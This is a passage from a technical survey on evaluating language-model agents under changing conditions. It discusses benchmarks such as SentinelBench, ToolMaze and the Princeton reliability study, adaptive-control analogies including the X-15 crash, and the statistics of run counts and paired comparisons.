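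The researchers gave three models one of two waiting tools. The sleep tool pauses the agent for a chosen number of seconds. The wait_for tool takes a description of the event, compares the page's text with an earlier copy every second, and calls the language model only when something new appears. The table gives success rates in percent, along with median costs at May 2026 prices and median reaction times for successful tasks. Newer models have since surpassed all three.

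| Model and tool | All tasks | Nothing happens | Passive | Active | Cost per task | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, wait_for | 75 | 95 | 92 | 50 | $0.23 | 52 s |
| GPT-5.4, sleep | 68 | 70 | 76 | 60 | $1.17 | 42 s |
| GPT-4o, wait_for | 48 | 95 | 63 | 12 | $0.13 | 23 s |
| GPT-4o, sleep | 46 | 100 | 53 | 14 | $0.29 | 49 s |
| Qwen3.5-9B, wait_for | 48 | 95 | 50 | 24 | $0.01 | 60 s |
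| Qwen3.5-9B, sleep | 49 | 95 | 39 | 36 | $0.02 | 124 s |

With GPT-5.4, using the sleep tool cost 5.1 times as much as waiting for a condition. Agents often slept for only 5 to 10 seconds at a time, or not at all, and each check of the page required another model call. GPT-5.4 also sometimes stopped early and reported that the event had not happened.

Nothing happens in 20 of the 100 tasks, so an agent that watched forever and did nothing would score 20% overall. GPT-4o with the sleep tool scored 46%, succeeding in all 20 of those tasks but only about a third of the other 80. On the same 80 tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded in about 70% with wait_for and 68% with sleep. The wait_for tool was better on passive tasks and worse on active ones, perhaps because it watches a single page and the information in active tasks is often hidden elsewhere.

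Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 with the same events spread over 40 minutes. Sleeping now cost $4.65 per task against $0.48, and the agent completed 56 tasks instead of 69. Most of its failures came from giving up too soon.

The square-root rule suggests what should have happened. If events take four times as long to arrive, the best interval doubles, so the whole run needs only twice as many checks. The cost of sleeping roughly quadrupled, which is what one would expect from an agent that kept checking at the same intervals. (Later calls also cost more because the agent's context keeps growing, so the number of checks may have risen by less.)

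SentinelBench has several limits. The timing of events is artificial, so an agent can't benefit from knowing how often a real page changes. Nearly all the events leave a lasting trace, so an agent that looks late can still pass. Reaction times leave out events the agent missed. The agent has only one thing to watch and no other work to do, so the benchmark doesn't test how it divides its checks among many facts.

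### People and models on four drifting options

*Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a task that does require dividing attention. Players choose among four options for 300 rounds. The average rewards start at 20, 40, 60 and 80, then drift at random with a weak pull back towards 50. The researchers compared existing data from 31 people with 15 runs for each version of six models, all now old: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1.

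People had the lowest regret. Models that answered without reasoning did much worse, and most committed too firmly to one option in roughly the first 50 rounds, as if the rewards were fixed. Reasoning brought the models' regret closer to the human level, especially for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1.

To see how each player explored, Zhang, Wang and colleagues fitted a formula to the choices. The chance of choosing option k is proportional to

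exp(β × (Q_k + φS_k + ρ × I_k))

Q_k is the player's estimated reward for option k, and S_k is the uncertainty of that estimate, which tends to grow while the player chooses other options. I_k is 1 if the player chose k in the previous round and 0 otherwise. A player with a high β makes few random choices, and one with a high ρ tends to repeat its previous choice. φ, the most relevant parameter here, measures how strongly the player favors uncertain options. A player with a positive φ returns to options partly because it hasn't chosen them for a while.

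People had a clearly positive φ. For Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, φ stayed negative even when the prompt asked them to think aloud, so they tended to avoid the options they knew least about. The reasoning models showed almost no tendency to seek out those options, although some had regret close to people's. Low regret therefore doesn't show that an agent re-checks sensibly, since random choices also refresh its information now and then.

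As in the purchasing example, every check in this game means giving up a reward. A tester could make the game more like real work by adding a "look" action that gives up little reward. The tester could then record how long the agent leaves each option unchecked and compare those gaps with the intervals computed from the Whittle index.

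## Measuring recovery after one change and after many

After an agent notices a change, it still has to recover. A tester can measure recovery with a performance curve, which plots the average result at each step across many runs. The tester should align the runs at the change point, not at step 1, because the change point varies between runs in a good test. Aligning them at step 1 would average results from before and after the change, making a sharp fall look gradual.

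### Reading a recovery curve

Four quantities describe a recovery. Each measures the gap between the agent's performance and the best performance possible after the change. The tester can calculate that best performance in a simulator or estimate it from runs in which the new rules apply from the start.

- The depth of the fall is the largest gap after the change.
- Recovery time is the number of steps until the gap shrinks to a stated size and stays there.
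- Lasting loss is the gap that remains once performance has levelled off.
- Harm before recovery is the sum of the gaps over all the steps until recovery.

In an invented example, two agents each check one invoice per step. After the tax rules change, the highest possible accuracy is 88%.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in steps 1–20 after the change | 40% | 70% |
| Correct in steps 21–50 | 84% | 70% |
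| Correct from step 51 | 84% | 88% |
| Depth of the fall | 48 points | 18 points |
| Recovery time, to within 5 points | 20 steps | 50 steps |
| Lasting loss | 4 points | 0 |
| Harm before recovery | 9.6 invoices | 9.0 invoices |

Agent 1 recovers more than twice as fast only because the tester accepts a 5-point gap. With a 2-point limit, it never recovers. Its lasting loss also adds another 19 invoices by step 500, twice the harm it did before recovering.

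Harm before recovery is dynamic regret counted only until the agent recovers. It treats all losses as interchangeable, but the company can correct a wrong invoice more easily than it can get back a wrong payment, so a tester should list irreversible mistakes separately.

Average curves can also mislead. If each run stays at 40% and then jumps to 88% at a different time, the average rises smoothly even though no run recovered gradually, so the tester should report the spread of recovery times, including the share of runs that never recovered. If runs that fail and end early are dropped from the average, the curve rises without any agent improving. Those runs should stay in and count as zero.

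### Repair, replan or abandon

An agent whose plan no longer works can repair it by changing only the broken parts, replan from scratch, or abandon the goal and hand it back to a person. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, works out when each choice is best. Let n be the number of remaining actions and d the share of them that the change breaks, either directly or because they depend on a broken action. The choices are then worth

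repair: V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ × n × δ_R(d)

replan: V − c_P − σ × n × δ_P

abandon: W

V is the value of the best plan now available, and Δ(d) is how much worse the repaired plan is than that plan. c_R(d) and c_P are the penalties for working out a repair and a new plan, respectively. δ_R(d) and δ_P measure how far the repaired and new plans depart from the old one, per remaining action. σ, the "stability price", is the penalty for each unit of departure, included because other people may have relied on the old plan. In the chair-buying task, for example, a new supplier may need a new approval from the manager.

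All the costs of repairing grow with the damage, while the cost of replanning stays the same, so repair is best up to some threshold of damage. The table shows the results of the formulas for Tewari's illustrative numbers. There are 30 actions left, the best plan is worth 40, a new plan costs 3 and abandoning is worth 30. A repair costs up to 6 and lowers the plan's value by up to 8.

| Stability price σ | Repair if the damage is below | Otherwise |
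|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | Replan |
| 0.25 | 65% | Replan |
| 0.5 | 64% | Abandon |

In the last row, a new plan would disrupt other people so much that handing the task back is better.

How far damage spreads through a plan depends on how its actions are linked. If one randomly chosen action breaks, the average number of affected actions is 1 + R/n, where n is the number of actions and R counts the pairs in which one action depends on the other, directly or through a chain. For 30 actions in a single chain, the average is 15.5. For three separate chains of ten, it is 5.5. The same change can therefore require replanning in one test but not in another. With a 32% threshold, the agent should replan after a break at any of the first 21 actions in the single chain, but only after a break at the first action of a shorter chain.

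If making a new plan takes no effort and nobody relies on the old one, the agent should replan after every disturbance. Language models produce plans with little effort, so the disruption caused by changing plans matters more for them than for older planning software. Measuring the damage from a disturbance also takes work, and Tewari shows that it is worthwhile only if the possible results would lead to different choices.

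Tewari, who works at an investment firm focused on AI, checked the theory's formulas on thousands of randomly generated cases but ran no experiments on agents. The checks are good evidence for the algebra, but not for the assumption that small repairs need few resources. The best data on that assumption come from *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares three ways of fixing a travel itinerary after a flight, hotel or attraction becomes unavailable. The first uses a language model to extract the traveller's requirements and a solver to build a new itinerary. The second repairs the old plan from its hierarchy of tasks, without a language model. In the third, a language model edits the itinerary directly. These are the September 2026 results, with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the language model.

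| Method | Correct, one disruption | Itinerary kept | Correct, several disruptions | Itinerary kept | Tokens per case, one disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replan | 97.0% | 65% | 93.0% | 57% | 1,369 |
| Repair | 96.8% | 93% | 89.0% | 87% | 0 |
| Edit | 87.8% | 93% | 67.0% | 86% | 23,469 |

Tewari takes the result for several disruptions as evidence that replanning works better than repair when the damage is extensive. I would not put much weight on that result, because replanning fixed only eight more itineraries than repair did, and repair ran out of time on twelve.

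Direct editing changed only one item in a typical itinerary but used 17 times as many tokens as replanning, so small repairs don't always take less compute. If even the smallest repair uses more tokens than a new plan, repairing is justified only when enough weight is placed on keeping the plan stable.

The overall score can hide whether a method gives up when a disruption can't be fixed. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, replanning fixed 338 of the 375 solvable single disruptions, and editing fixed 318. But editing recognized all 125 impossible cases, while replanning recognized only 85, so editing scored higher overall.

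All of these disruptions occur before the trip starts. To test how an agent responds to disruption during a run, a tester can make an early action fail in some runs and a late one in others, then record whether the agent repairs its plan, replans or gives up, and how much of the original plan it keeps.

### When Tools Fail

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, measured how often agents recover when a tool stops working properly. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. Each task comes in a version without faults and in four versions with a fault:

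- a temporary error, such as "service temporarily unavailable"
- a permanent error, such as "tool permanently removed"
- temporary wrong data, such as the weather in Tokyo when the agent asked about Beijing
- permanent wrong data

A temporary fault affects only the first call, so the agent should try again. After a permanent fault, it should switch to another tool or chain of tools. A quarter of the tasks offer no alternative, and in those the agent should stop and report the problem. In the other tasks, the fault affects whichever interchangeable tool the agent tries first, so no agent can avoid it by luck.

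The table shows the percentage of tasks that three of the nine models completed in June 2026, with and without a warning in the instructions that tools may fail.

| Model | No fault | Temporary error | Permanent error | Temporary wrong data | Permanent wrong data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 76.3 | 75.5 | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 |
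| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | 68.8 | 65.3 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0 | 42.3 | 18.8 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, warned | 44.5 | 48.8 | 24.0 | 9.5 | 6.0 |

The tasks without faults apparently used the same instructions both times, so the differences in that column roughly indicate how much the results vary by chance. The largest difference among the nine models is 3.5 points.

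With the warning, temporary errors barely affected Claude Sonnet 4.6's performance. The model could evidently retry a failed call, but often didn't unless it was told that tools can fail. Wrong data hurt performance far more, even though Zhu and colleagues had deliberately made the errors obvious. An outdated price looks normal, so agents would probably have even more trouble with it.

Among runs with a fault, the recovery rate is the share in which the agent took a valid way out, whether or not it then finished the task. For warned agents, it averaged 81% after temporary errors, 38% after permanent errors, 28% after temporary wrong data and 18% after permanent wrong data. An agent that adapts but never checks the result, a common failure in STT-Arena, could still score well on this measure.

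Recovery cost measures the share of an agent's tool calls after a fault that were unnecessary. If the agent needs at least c* calls to finish after the fault and uses c, its recovery cost is 1 − c*/c, so an agent that needs four calls and makes eight scores 0.5. A run that reaches the fault and then fails scores 1, but a run that never reaches the fault scores 0, which makes the average misleadingly low. Without the warning, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had a lower average than GLM-5.1 under permanent wrong data (0.68 against 0.89), although it completed fewer tasks (4.5% against 8.5%). Qwen failed 95.5% of its runs, so an average of 0.68 means that at least 27% of them never reached the fault. Averaging only over runs that reached the fault would remove this distortion.

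Agents were bad at stopping when a task had no alternative solution. After a permanent error, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 55 of 100 tasks that had a simple substitute, but stopped correctly in only 6 of the 100 that had none. The standard instructions may partly explain this, since they require the agent to complete every part of the task and don't mention stopping.

In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in models from 2025 and earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 72% of tasks with contradictory requirements, but only 16% of tasks from which the researchers had removed a necessary tool. They also showed models a tool error in 300 cases and recorded the next action. Gemini 3 Pro switched to the intended substitute in 78% of cases, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 44% and retried the broken tool in 24%. Recording the next action helps explain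 a low recovery rate, although retrying is sometimes the right choice.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that recovery is a separate ability that improves slowly with model size. Across six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a success rate 17.9 points higher without faults, but a recovery rate only 4.9 points higher. This evidence is limited because the sample is small, the models come from different families, and recovery rates under wrong data are too low to leave much room for differences between models.

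ToolMaze also breaks each tool on its first use, so its agents never have to give up a tool that has worked for them. Giving up such a tool is often the hard part of adapting to a change. A tester could include it by letting the tool work for the first ten calls before breaking it.

### From one change to many

If changes don't affect each other, a test with one change predicts the result of a test with many. Agent 2 in the invoice example loses 9 invoices per change. With a change every 100 steps, it should lose 9 invoices per 100 steps compared with the best possible result. If it loses 15, the changes are making each other worse.

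Tewari suggests that this is because each repair leaves the plan a little harder to work with. Under this assumption, an agent should repair its plan several times, then rebuild it once this "patch debt" outweighs the extra work of making a new plan. If the debt never gets that large, repairing forever can be best. The assumption fails for some repairs, which also tidy up the plan. A tester can check whether it holds by plotting the harm from each change against the number of repairs since the last rebuild. A tester can't detect the effect from EvoArena's chain accuracy, because that falls in longer chains even without patch debt.

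The same model implies that an agent shouldn't respond to every change. If each revision takes a fixed amount of resources, the best policy is to ignore small mismatches, so the agent is right to keep a plan it wouldn't choose if it were starting afresh. A fair grader compares the loss from keeping the outdated plan with the resources needed to revise it.

Engineers in the field of adaptive control have studied continual change for much longer. They design controllers that adjust to changing systems, such as an aircraft that gets lighter as it burns fuel. Their theorems typically assume that equations of a known form describe the system and that the controller adjusts a set of numbers by a fixed rule. Language-model agents don't meet these conditions, so the theorems don't cover them and serve here only as sources of test designs.

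### Noise and lag

Suppose an agent estimates a supplier's reliability by averaging its last w observations. Each observation contains random noise with standard deviation s, and the true value drifts by d per step. A longer average cancels more noise, leaving a squared error of s²/w. But its observations are about w/2 steps old on average, so the estimate lags behind the true value by about dw/2. Together,

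squared error ≈ s²/w + (dw/2)²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best length,

w = (2s²/d²)^(1/3)

With s = 0.3 and d = 0.001, the best w is about 56. If the drift is ten times as fast, the best w is about 12. The table shows the typical error, which is the square root of the formula, for both lengths.

| Observations averaged | Drift of 0.001 per step | Drift of 0.01 per step |
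|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.087 | 0.105 |
| 56 | 0.049 | 0.283 |

Even when the agent averages the best number of observations for each drift rate, the typical error rises from 0.049 under the slower drift to 0.105 under the faster one. An agent that keeps averaging 56 observations does much worse.

One test is to raise the rate of change until the agent's typical error exceeds a set limit, such as 0.1, and report that rate. With noise of 0.3, the best simple average of recent observations stays within that limit up to a drift of about 0.0086 per step. An agent that fails at a drift of 0.002 therefore falls well short of what is possible with this noise.

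The errors also show what is wrong with the agent's estimates. If the estimates consistently trail the true value, the agent relies too much on old observations. If they scatter widely on both sides, it reacts too strongly to noise. The tester should keep the noise the same at every drift rate. The tester should also reverse the direction of the drift at random times, because an agent that recognizes a steady trend can extrapolate it and do better than any average of past observations.

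Rules and interfaces have no natural rate of drift, so the tester can shorten the interval between changes instead. The tester might then report that the agent keeps at least 90% of its performance when a rule changes every 50 steps, but not every 25.

### What the agent never exercises

An agent can perform perfectly without learning how its system works. Suppose a delivery costs a × weight + b × distance, and the weight in every order so far has been twice the distance. An agent that believes a = 3 and b = 1 predicts the same prices for these orders as one that believes a = 2 and b = 3. For an order with a weight of 1 and a distance of 1, the first predicts a price of 4 and the second predicts 5.

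Control engineers call the missing condition persistent excitation. The inputs must vary enough, within every time window of a certain length, for the controller to estimate each unknown number separately. The variation must continue because what the controller learned from inputs long ago may no longer be true.

Good results therefore don't show that an agent has learned the parts of the environment it has never used. An agent that has bought successfully from A for 1,000 orders may know nothing about the current returns procedure. To test this, the tester can list the rules the agent has used in each run, change one it hasn't used, and then assign a task that depends on that rule. The agent can't be expected to know the new rule in advance, so the tester scores whether it checks the rule first or acts on an assumption.

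### Switching too fast

A system that is stable under each of two sets of rules can become unstable when it switches between them. Suppose two errors, x and y, each shrink by half at every step. At each step, the first set of rules also adds twice the old value of y to x, while the second adds twice the old value of x to y. Both errors die out under either set alone. But if the rules switch after every step, the errors grow about 4.5-fold every two steps. If the rules switch after every five steps, the errors die out.

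The time between switches is called the dwell time, and a long enough dwell time guarantees that systems like this one are stable. Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky prove a related result for an adaptive flight controller in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*. The controller's behaviour stays within bounds if the commands it has to follow change slowly enough.

An agent could have similar trouble with a website that alternates between two checkout procedures. It may handle both, but each switch can leave behind a half-filled basket or an outdated note, and the next switch may come before the agent has cleaned up. The tester should first confirm that the agent can handle each procedure alone, then alternate between them at shorter and shorter average intervals. The tester should report the shortest average interval at which a switch does no more harm than an isolated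 change.

### The counterexamples of Rohrs and colleagues

By the early 1980s, engineers had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable. Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein then showed in simulations that such controllers could fail because of small effects the proofs had left out.

In their best-known example, the controller's design assumes a simple system that stays stable however strongly the controller reacts to errors. The simulated system also has a fast component that the design ignores, which makes it unstable once the feedback gain, the strength of the reaction, exceeds about 17. A small, constant oscillation in the measurements means that some error always remains, so the adjustment rule keeps raising the gain. The system can work well for a long time while the gain rises towards the limit.

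The corresponding test for an agent is a long run with small, harmless fluctuations and no real change. For instance, prices could vary by 1% around a fixed average for 1,000 orders. The tester compares performance at the start and end of the run, and counts the rules, checks and workarounds the agent has added to its notes. A growing list is a warning even if the results still look good.

A test should also include effects that the agent's developers ignored. Gibson and Annaswamy designed an aircraft controller as if the aircraft didn't flex, then evaluated it with flexing and time delays included. A tester could similarly delay some tool responses or deliver them out of order.

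### The X-15 crash

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that made nearly 200 successful flights between 1959 and 1968. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which kept its gains as high as possible by lowering them when oscillations at around 0.5 cycles per second became too strong and raising them otherwise. Pilots generally rated this aircraft at least as highly as the other two.

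On 15 November 1967, an X-15 went out of control at 230,000 feet and broke up, killing the pilot, Michael J. Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only one in aerospace to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the X–15 flight that crashed after an electrical disturbance. They represented the disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spinning dive, and the controller could not pull it out because its gain began to oscillate. A modern adaptive controller, designed to allow for weakened control surfaces and to limit its own adjustments, completed the same simulated flight safely.

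The simulation doesn't establish the cause of the crash. The 80% loss is an assumption, and the simulated aircraft never recovered from its spin, whereas Adams did. Dydek and colleagues also claim that a modern controller would have made every X-15 flight safe, but one simulated failure is far too little evidence for that. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) uses reconstructed flight data to give a broader explanation that includes failures of the electrical power, instruments and flight controls, the design of the pilot's displays and controls, and the pilot's decisions.

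The case still suggests a useful test, in which the tester abruptly weakens one of the agent's tools after a long period of success. For example, the ordering tool could start carrying out only one order in five while confirming all of them. An agent that responds by resending every order may create duplicates, cancel them and then run short of stock. The tester should count such reversals and record how long the agent takes to stop and alert a person.

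## Number of runs, analysis and reporting

Success rates, detection delays and recovery times are averages over runs, so they can be badly wrong if the runs are few or too alike. With 300 runs, a tester could repeat one schedule of changes 300 times to measure reliability under that schedule, or try 300 schedules once each to measure average reliability across schedules.

### Consistency and reliability across changes

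Repeating one schedule of changes measures consistency, which is whether the agent gets the same result when the same things happen. Drawing a new schedule for every run measures reliability across changes. A company usually cares more about reliability across changes, because next month's price rises won't repeat last month's. Consistency is more useful to a developer, who can investigate a failure that comes back every time.

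The score pass^k, the chance that k attempts all succeed, means something different in each case. In an invented example, an agent succeeds in 95% of runs when a change comes early and 55% when it comes late. Early and late changes are equally common, so it succeeds in 75% of runs overall.

| How the tester chooses three runs | pass^3 |
|---|---|
| Repeats a schedule with an early change | 86% |
| Repeats a schedule with a late change | 17% |
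| Repeats each schedule and averages the two results | 51% |
| Draws a new schedule for every run | 42% |

The agent has a 51% chance of handling the same change three times in a row and a 42% chance of handling three separate changes. The first figure can never be lower than the second, because successes are concentrated on the easy schedules. Reporting pass^3 from repeated schedules therefore makes the agent look more dependable than a customer would find it.

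In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested how changes in the environment affect reliability on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. They ran each task three times in an identical environment, then replaced two of the three runs with runs in environments that looked slightly different. In their April 2026 results, pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 45.4% to 41.6% for GPT-5, and from 35.7% to 35.5% for Kimi 2.5. Only Claude's drop was statistically significant. The differences were cosmetic and lasted for the whole run, so changes to prices or rules would probably cause a larger drop.

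### The Princeton reliability study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026), is the broadest attempt to measure reliability separately from accuracy. It borrows four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and measures them with twelve metrics. None of the metrics was designed for changes during a run, but most can be adapted.

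| Dimension | Metrics | How to adapt them to drift |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same mix of actions, same order of actions, same resources used | Repeat one schedule and compare only runs that had the same change |
| Robustness | Success with faulty tools, altered interfaces or reworded instructions, each divided by normal success | Start the fault or alteration partway through the run |
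| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score, which combines them | Ask for the agent's confidence before and after the change |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation, severity of violations | Change a rule and count violations of the new one |

An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident about the tasks it gets right than about those it gets wrong.

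The preprint tested 14 models, and the final version covers 15. Each model attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that have no known grading errors. It did every task five times under the same conditions. Further runs used reworded instructions, altered tool interfaces or induced tool failures. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA.

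That finding partly reflects how the overall score is calculated. It averages consistency, predictability and robustness, leaving out safety so that a good average can't hide rare disasters. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% but robustness only from 0.84 to 0.99, so a third of the score has little room to improve. The separate dimensions are more informative than the overall score. Predictability ranges from 0.43 to 0.84 and is highest for the more accurate agents, while consistency stays between 0.69 and 0.84.

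The newest models on the tracker are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, from April and May 2026. All three are more accurate than their predecessors, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

The tracker also corrects a mistake in the preprint. Outcome consistency is now the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. It is 1 if all the runs end the same way and 0 if half succeed. The original formula gave zero to every task with even one differing result, so the consistency scores of 30% to 75% in early accounts of the study are too low. The corrected scores run from 0.55 to 0.87.

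The consistency formula gives a perfect score to an agent that always fails, which is probably why the least accurate agent on the tracker scores 0.80, higher than ten of the other fourteen agents. The formula also overstates consistency when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because five runs can't split evenly and often split 4 to 1 or 5 to 0 by luck. Scores from different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

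The high robustness scores are weak evidence of how well agents handle drift. Rabanser and colleagues made 20% of tool calls fail, at a constant rate throughout the run. In their published pseudocode, the test software retries each failed call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail in 10.5% of cases, so only about 2% of calls return an error to the agent. The altered interfaces appear to be in place from the start of each run, so the agent never has to switch from an older version during the run. Rabanser and colleagues call for benchmarks in which databases and interfaces change.

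Metrics that compare the order and mix of actions are the hardest to apply when the environment changes, because an agent ought to act differently after a change. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, give differences late in a run more weight than early ones, on the grounds that an agent should have settled on an approach by then. But if the environment changes at step 400, a difference at step 410 may be what the tester hopes to see. The weights would make sense only for comparing runs with the same change.

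Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a plain-language summary of the preprint, consider whether reliability will stop mattering once agents are accurate enough. They think that high-stakes work without supervision would require an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. Showing that an agent has reached even the lower figure takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. (If a tester sees no failures in n runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.)

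### What 50 games can show

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, published in February 2026, changes the environment during each run but has too few runs to support some of its conclusions. The agent moves around a grid, sees only the nearby cells, and has to collect three keys and leave through a door. Every 25 steps the environment can shift, altering how reliable the agent's actions are and how much energy they use. Every 50 steps the agent is moved to another cell, and every 100 steps its abilities change. Each model played 50 games on each of three grid sizes. The table shows the percentage of games each model won.

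| Model | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48 | 40 | 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 22 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 28 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 | 42 | 32 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The paper stresses that the rankings are unstable, since Gemini 3 Pro leads on the smallest and largest grids and Gemini 3 Flash on the middle one. It suggests that different strategies suit different conditions. Chance is a simpler explanation. For a win rate p over n games, the 95% interval is about

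p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.48 and n = 50, the margin of error is 14 percentage points, so GPT-5.2's true win rate on the small grid could be from 34% to 62%. Gemini 3 Pro's lead on that grid is a single game. On the middle grid, Gemini 3 Pro trails Gemini 3 Flash by 14 points, but the margin of error for that difference is about 18 points. A chi-squared test, which checks whether several rates differ by more than chance would produce, shows no significant difference among the top four models on any grid. The only ranking the data firmly support is that Qwen3-235B is worse than the rest.

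The models apparently played the same 50 games, so comparing them game by game might have revealed more.

The paper also varied one difficulty at a time and ran only five games per setting. It reports that some models did best at medium levels of noise, and that GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect when the game moved it every 10 steps. But five wins out of five are compatible with a true win rate as low as 48%. A model with a true win rate of 60% at every setting would score 40% or less about a third of the time and 80% or more about a third of the time. Its results across several settings would show peaks and dips caused only by chance.

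More games also wouldn't fix the problem that some games end before the environment changes. On the small grid, GPT-5 mini's winning games lasted 23 steps on average, so many of them ended before the first shift at step 25 and don't measure how the model copes with a shift.

### How many runs a comparison takes

Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of runs without a change, and the tester wants to be able to detect a fall to 70%. The usual standard is a 5% level, meaning that the test reports a difference in only 5% of cases where none exists, and 80% power, meaning that it detects a real fall of this size in 80% of cases. If the two groups of runs are unrelated, each needs

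n = (1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and m is their average. With 0.8 and 0.7, n is about 293, or 586 runs in all.

Pairing can cut this by more than half. The tester matches each run that has a change with one that is the same in every other way. Pairs in which both runs succeed or both fail say nothing about which condition is harder. If b is the share of pairs that fail only with the change and c the share that fail only without it, the number of pairs is

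n = (1.96 × √(b + c) + 0.84 × √(b + c − (b − c)²))² / (b − c)²

If 14% of pairs fail only with the change and 4% fail only without it, the fall is again 10 points, but about 139 pairs (278 runs) are enough. In the next table, the 4% stays fixed and the size of the fall varies.

| Fall in success | Unpaired runs per condition | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | 81 | 53 |
| 80% to 70% | 293 | 139 |
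| 80% to 75% | 1,094 | 406 |

Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many unpaired runs. Measuring each cause of a loss separately therefore takes many more runs than measuring the total, because each part is smaller than the whole. In the invented chair-buying results, switching suppliers after a message accounted for 4 points (82% against 78%). With 100 unpaired runs of each version, the interval around that figure would extend 11 points either way.

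Comparing how much a change lowers two agents' success rates takes even more runs, because the tester has to estimate four rates, one for each agent with and without the change. If one agent falls from 80% to 70% and another from 80% to 60%, showing that the second falls further takes about 600 unpaired runs in each of the four conditions. Few benchmarks use nearly that many, so there is good reason to doubt claims that one agent handles change better than another unless the gap is large.

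The tester should set the number of runs in advance. Checking the results five times during the runs and stopping as soon as they look significant raises the chance of a false finding from 5% to about 14%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that picking the best of several results afterwards is just as misleading.

A small pilot can help a tester decide how many times to repeat each task. *VitaBench* (2025), a benchmark of everyday services, chose its number of repeats by running 32 trials and then drawing smaller samples from them. A tester can do the same to see how much the average varies at each sample size.

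### What shared seeds can and can't match

A seed is the number that starts a random number generator. If two runs share a seed, the simulator can give them the same orders, tool failures and delivery delays, so that the environment change is the only planned difference between them. The tester should draw these events before the run or use a separate generator for each kind of event. If a single generator produced them all during the run, one extra tool call by the agent would shift every later random event, and the two runs would no longer match.

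The agent's own randomness is harder to match. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2. Each configuration ran through all the tasks ten times, and the scores of its best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. This happened even at temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most likely next word. Small numerical differences in how servers process requests can change a word, and the attempts typically diverged within the first 1% of their text.

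Shared seeds give both runs in a pair the same randomness in the environment, but not in the agent. If most failures come from the agent's own randomness, pairing helps little. When the two results in a pair are independent, the formula gives 296 pairs to detect a fall from 80% to 70%, which is about as many runs as without pairing. Copying a run just before the change and continuing it both with and without the change, as Ye did with groups of interchangeable tools, makes the two runs identical up to that point.

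Lowering the temperature to reduce noise is a bad idea because it can also change how well the agent performs. With the same software, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) also advises against it.

To analyse the pairs, the tester can use McNemar's test, which Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues applied to tasks that an agent solved in all three runs. With B pairs that fail only with the change and C that fail only without it, the statistic is

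(B − C)² / (B + C)

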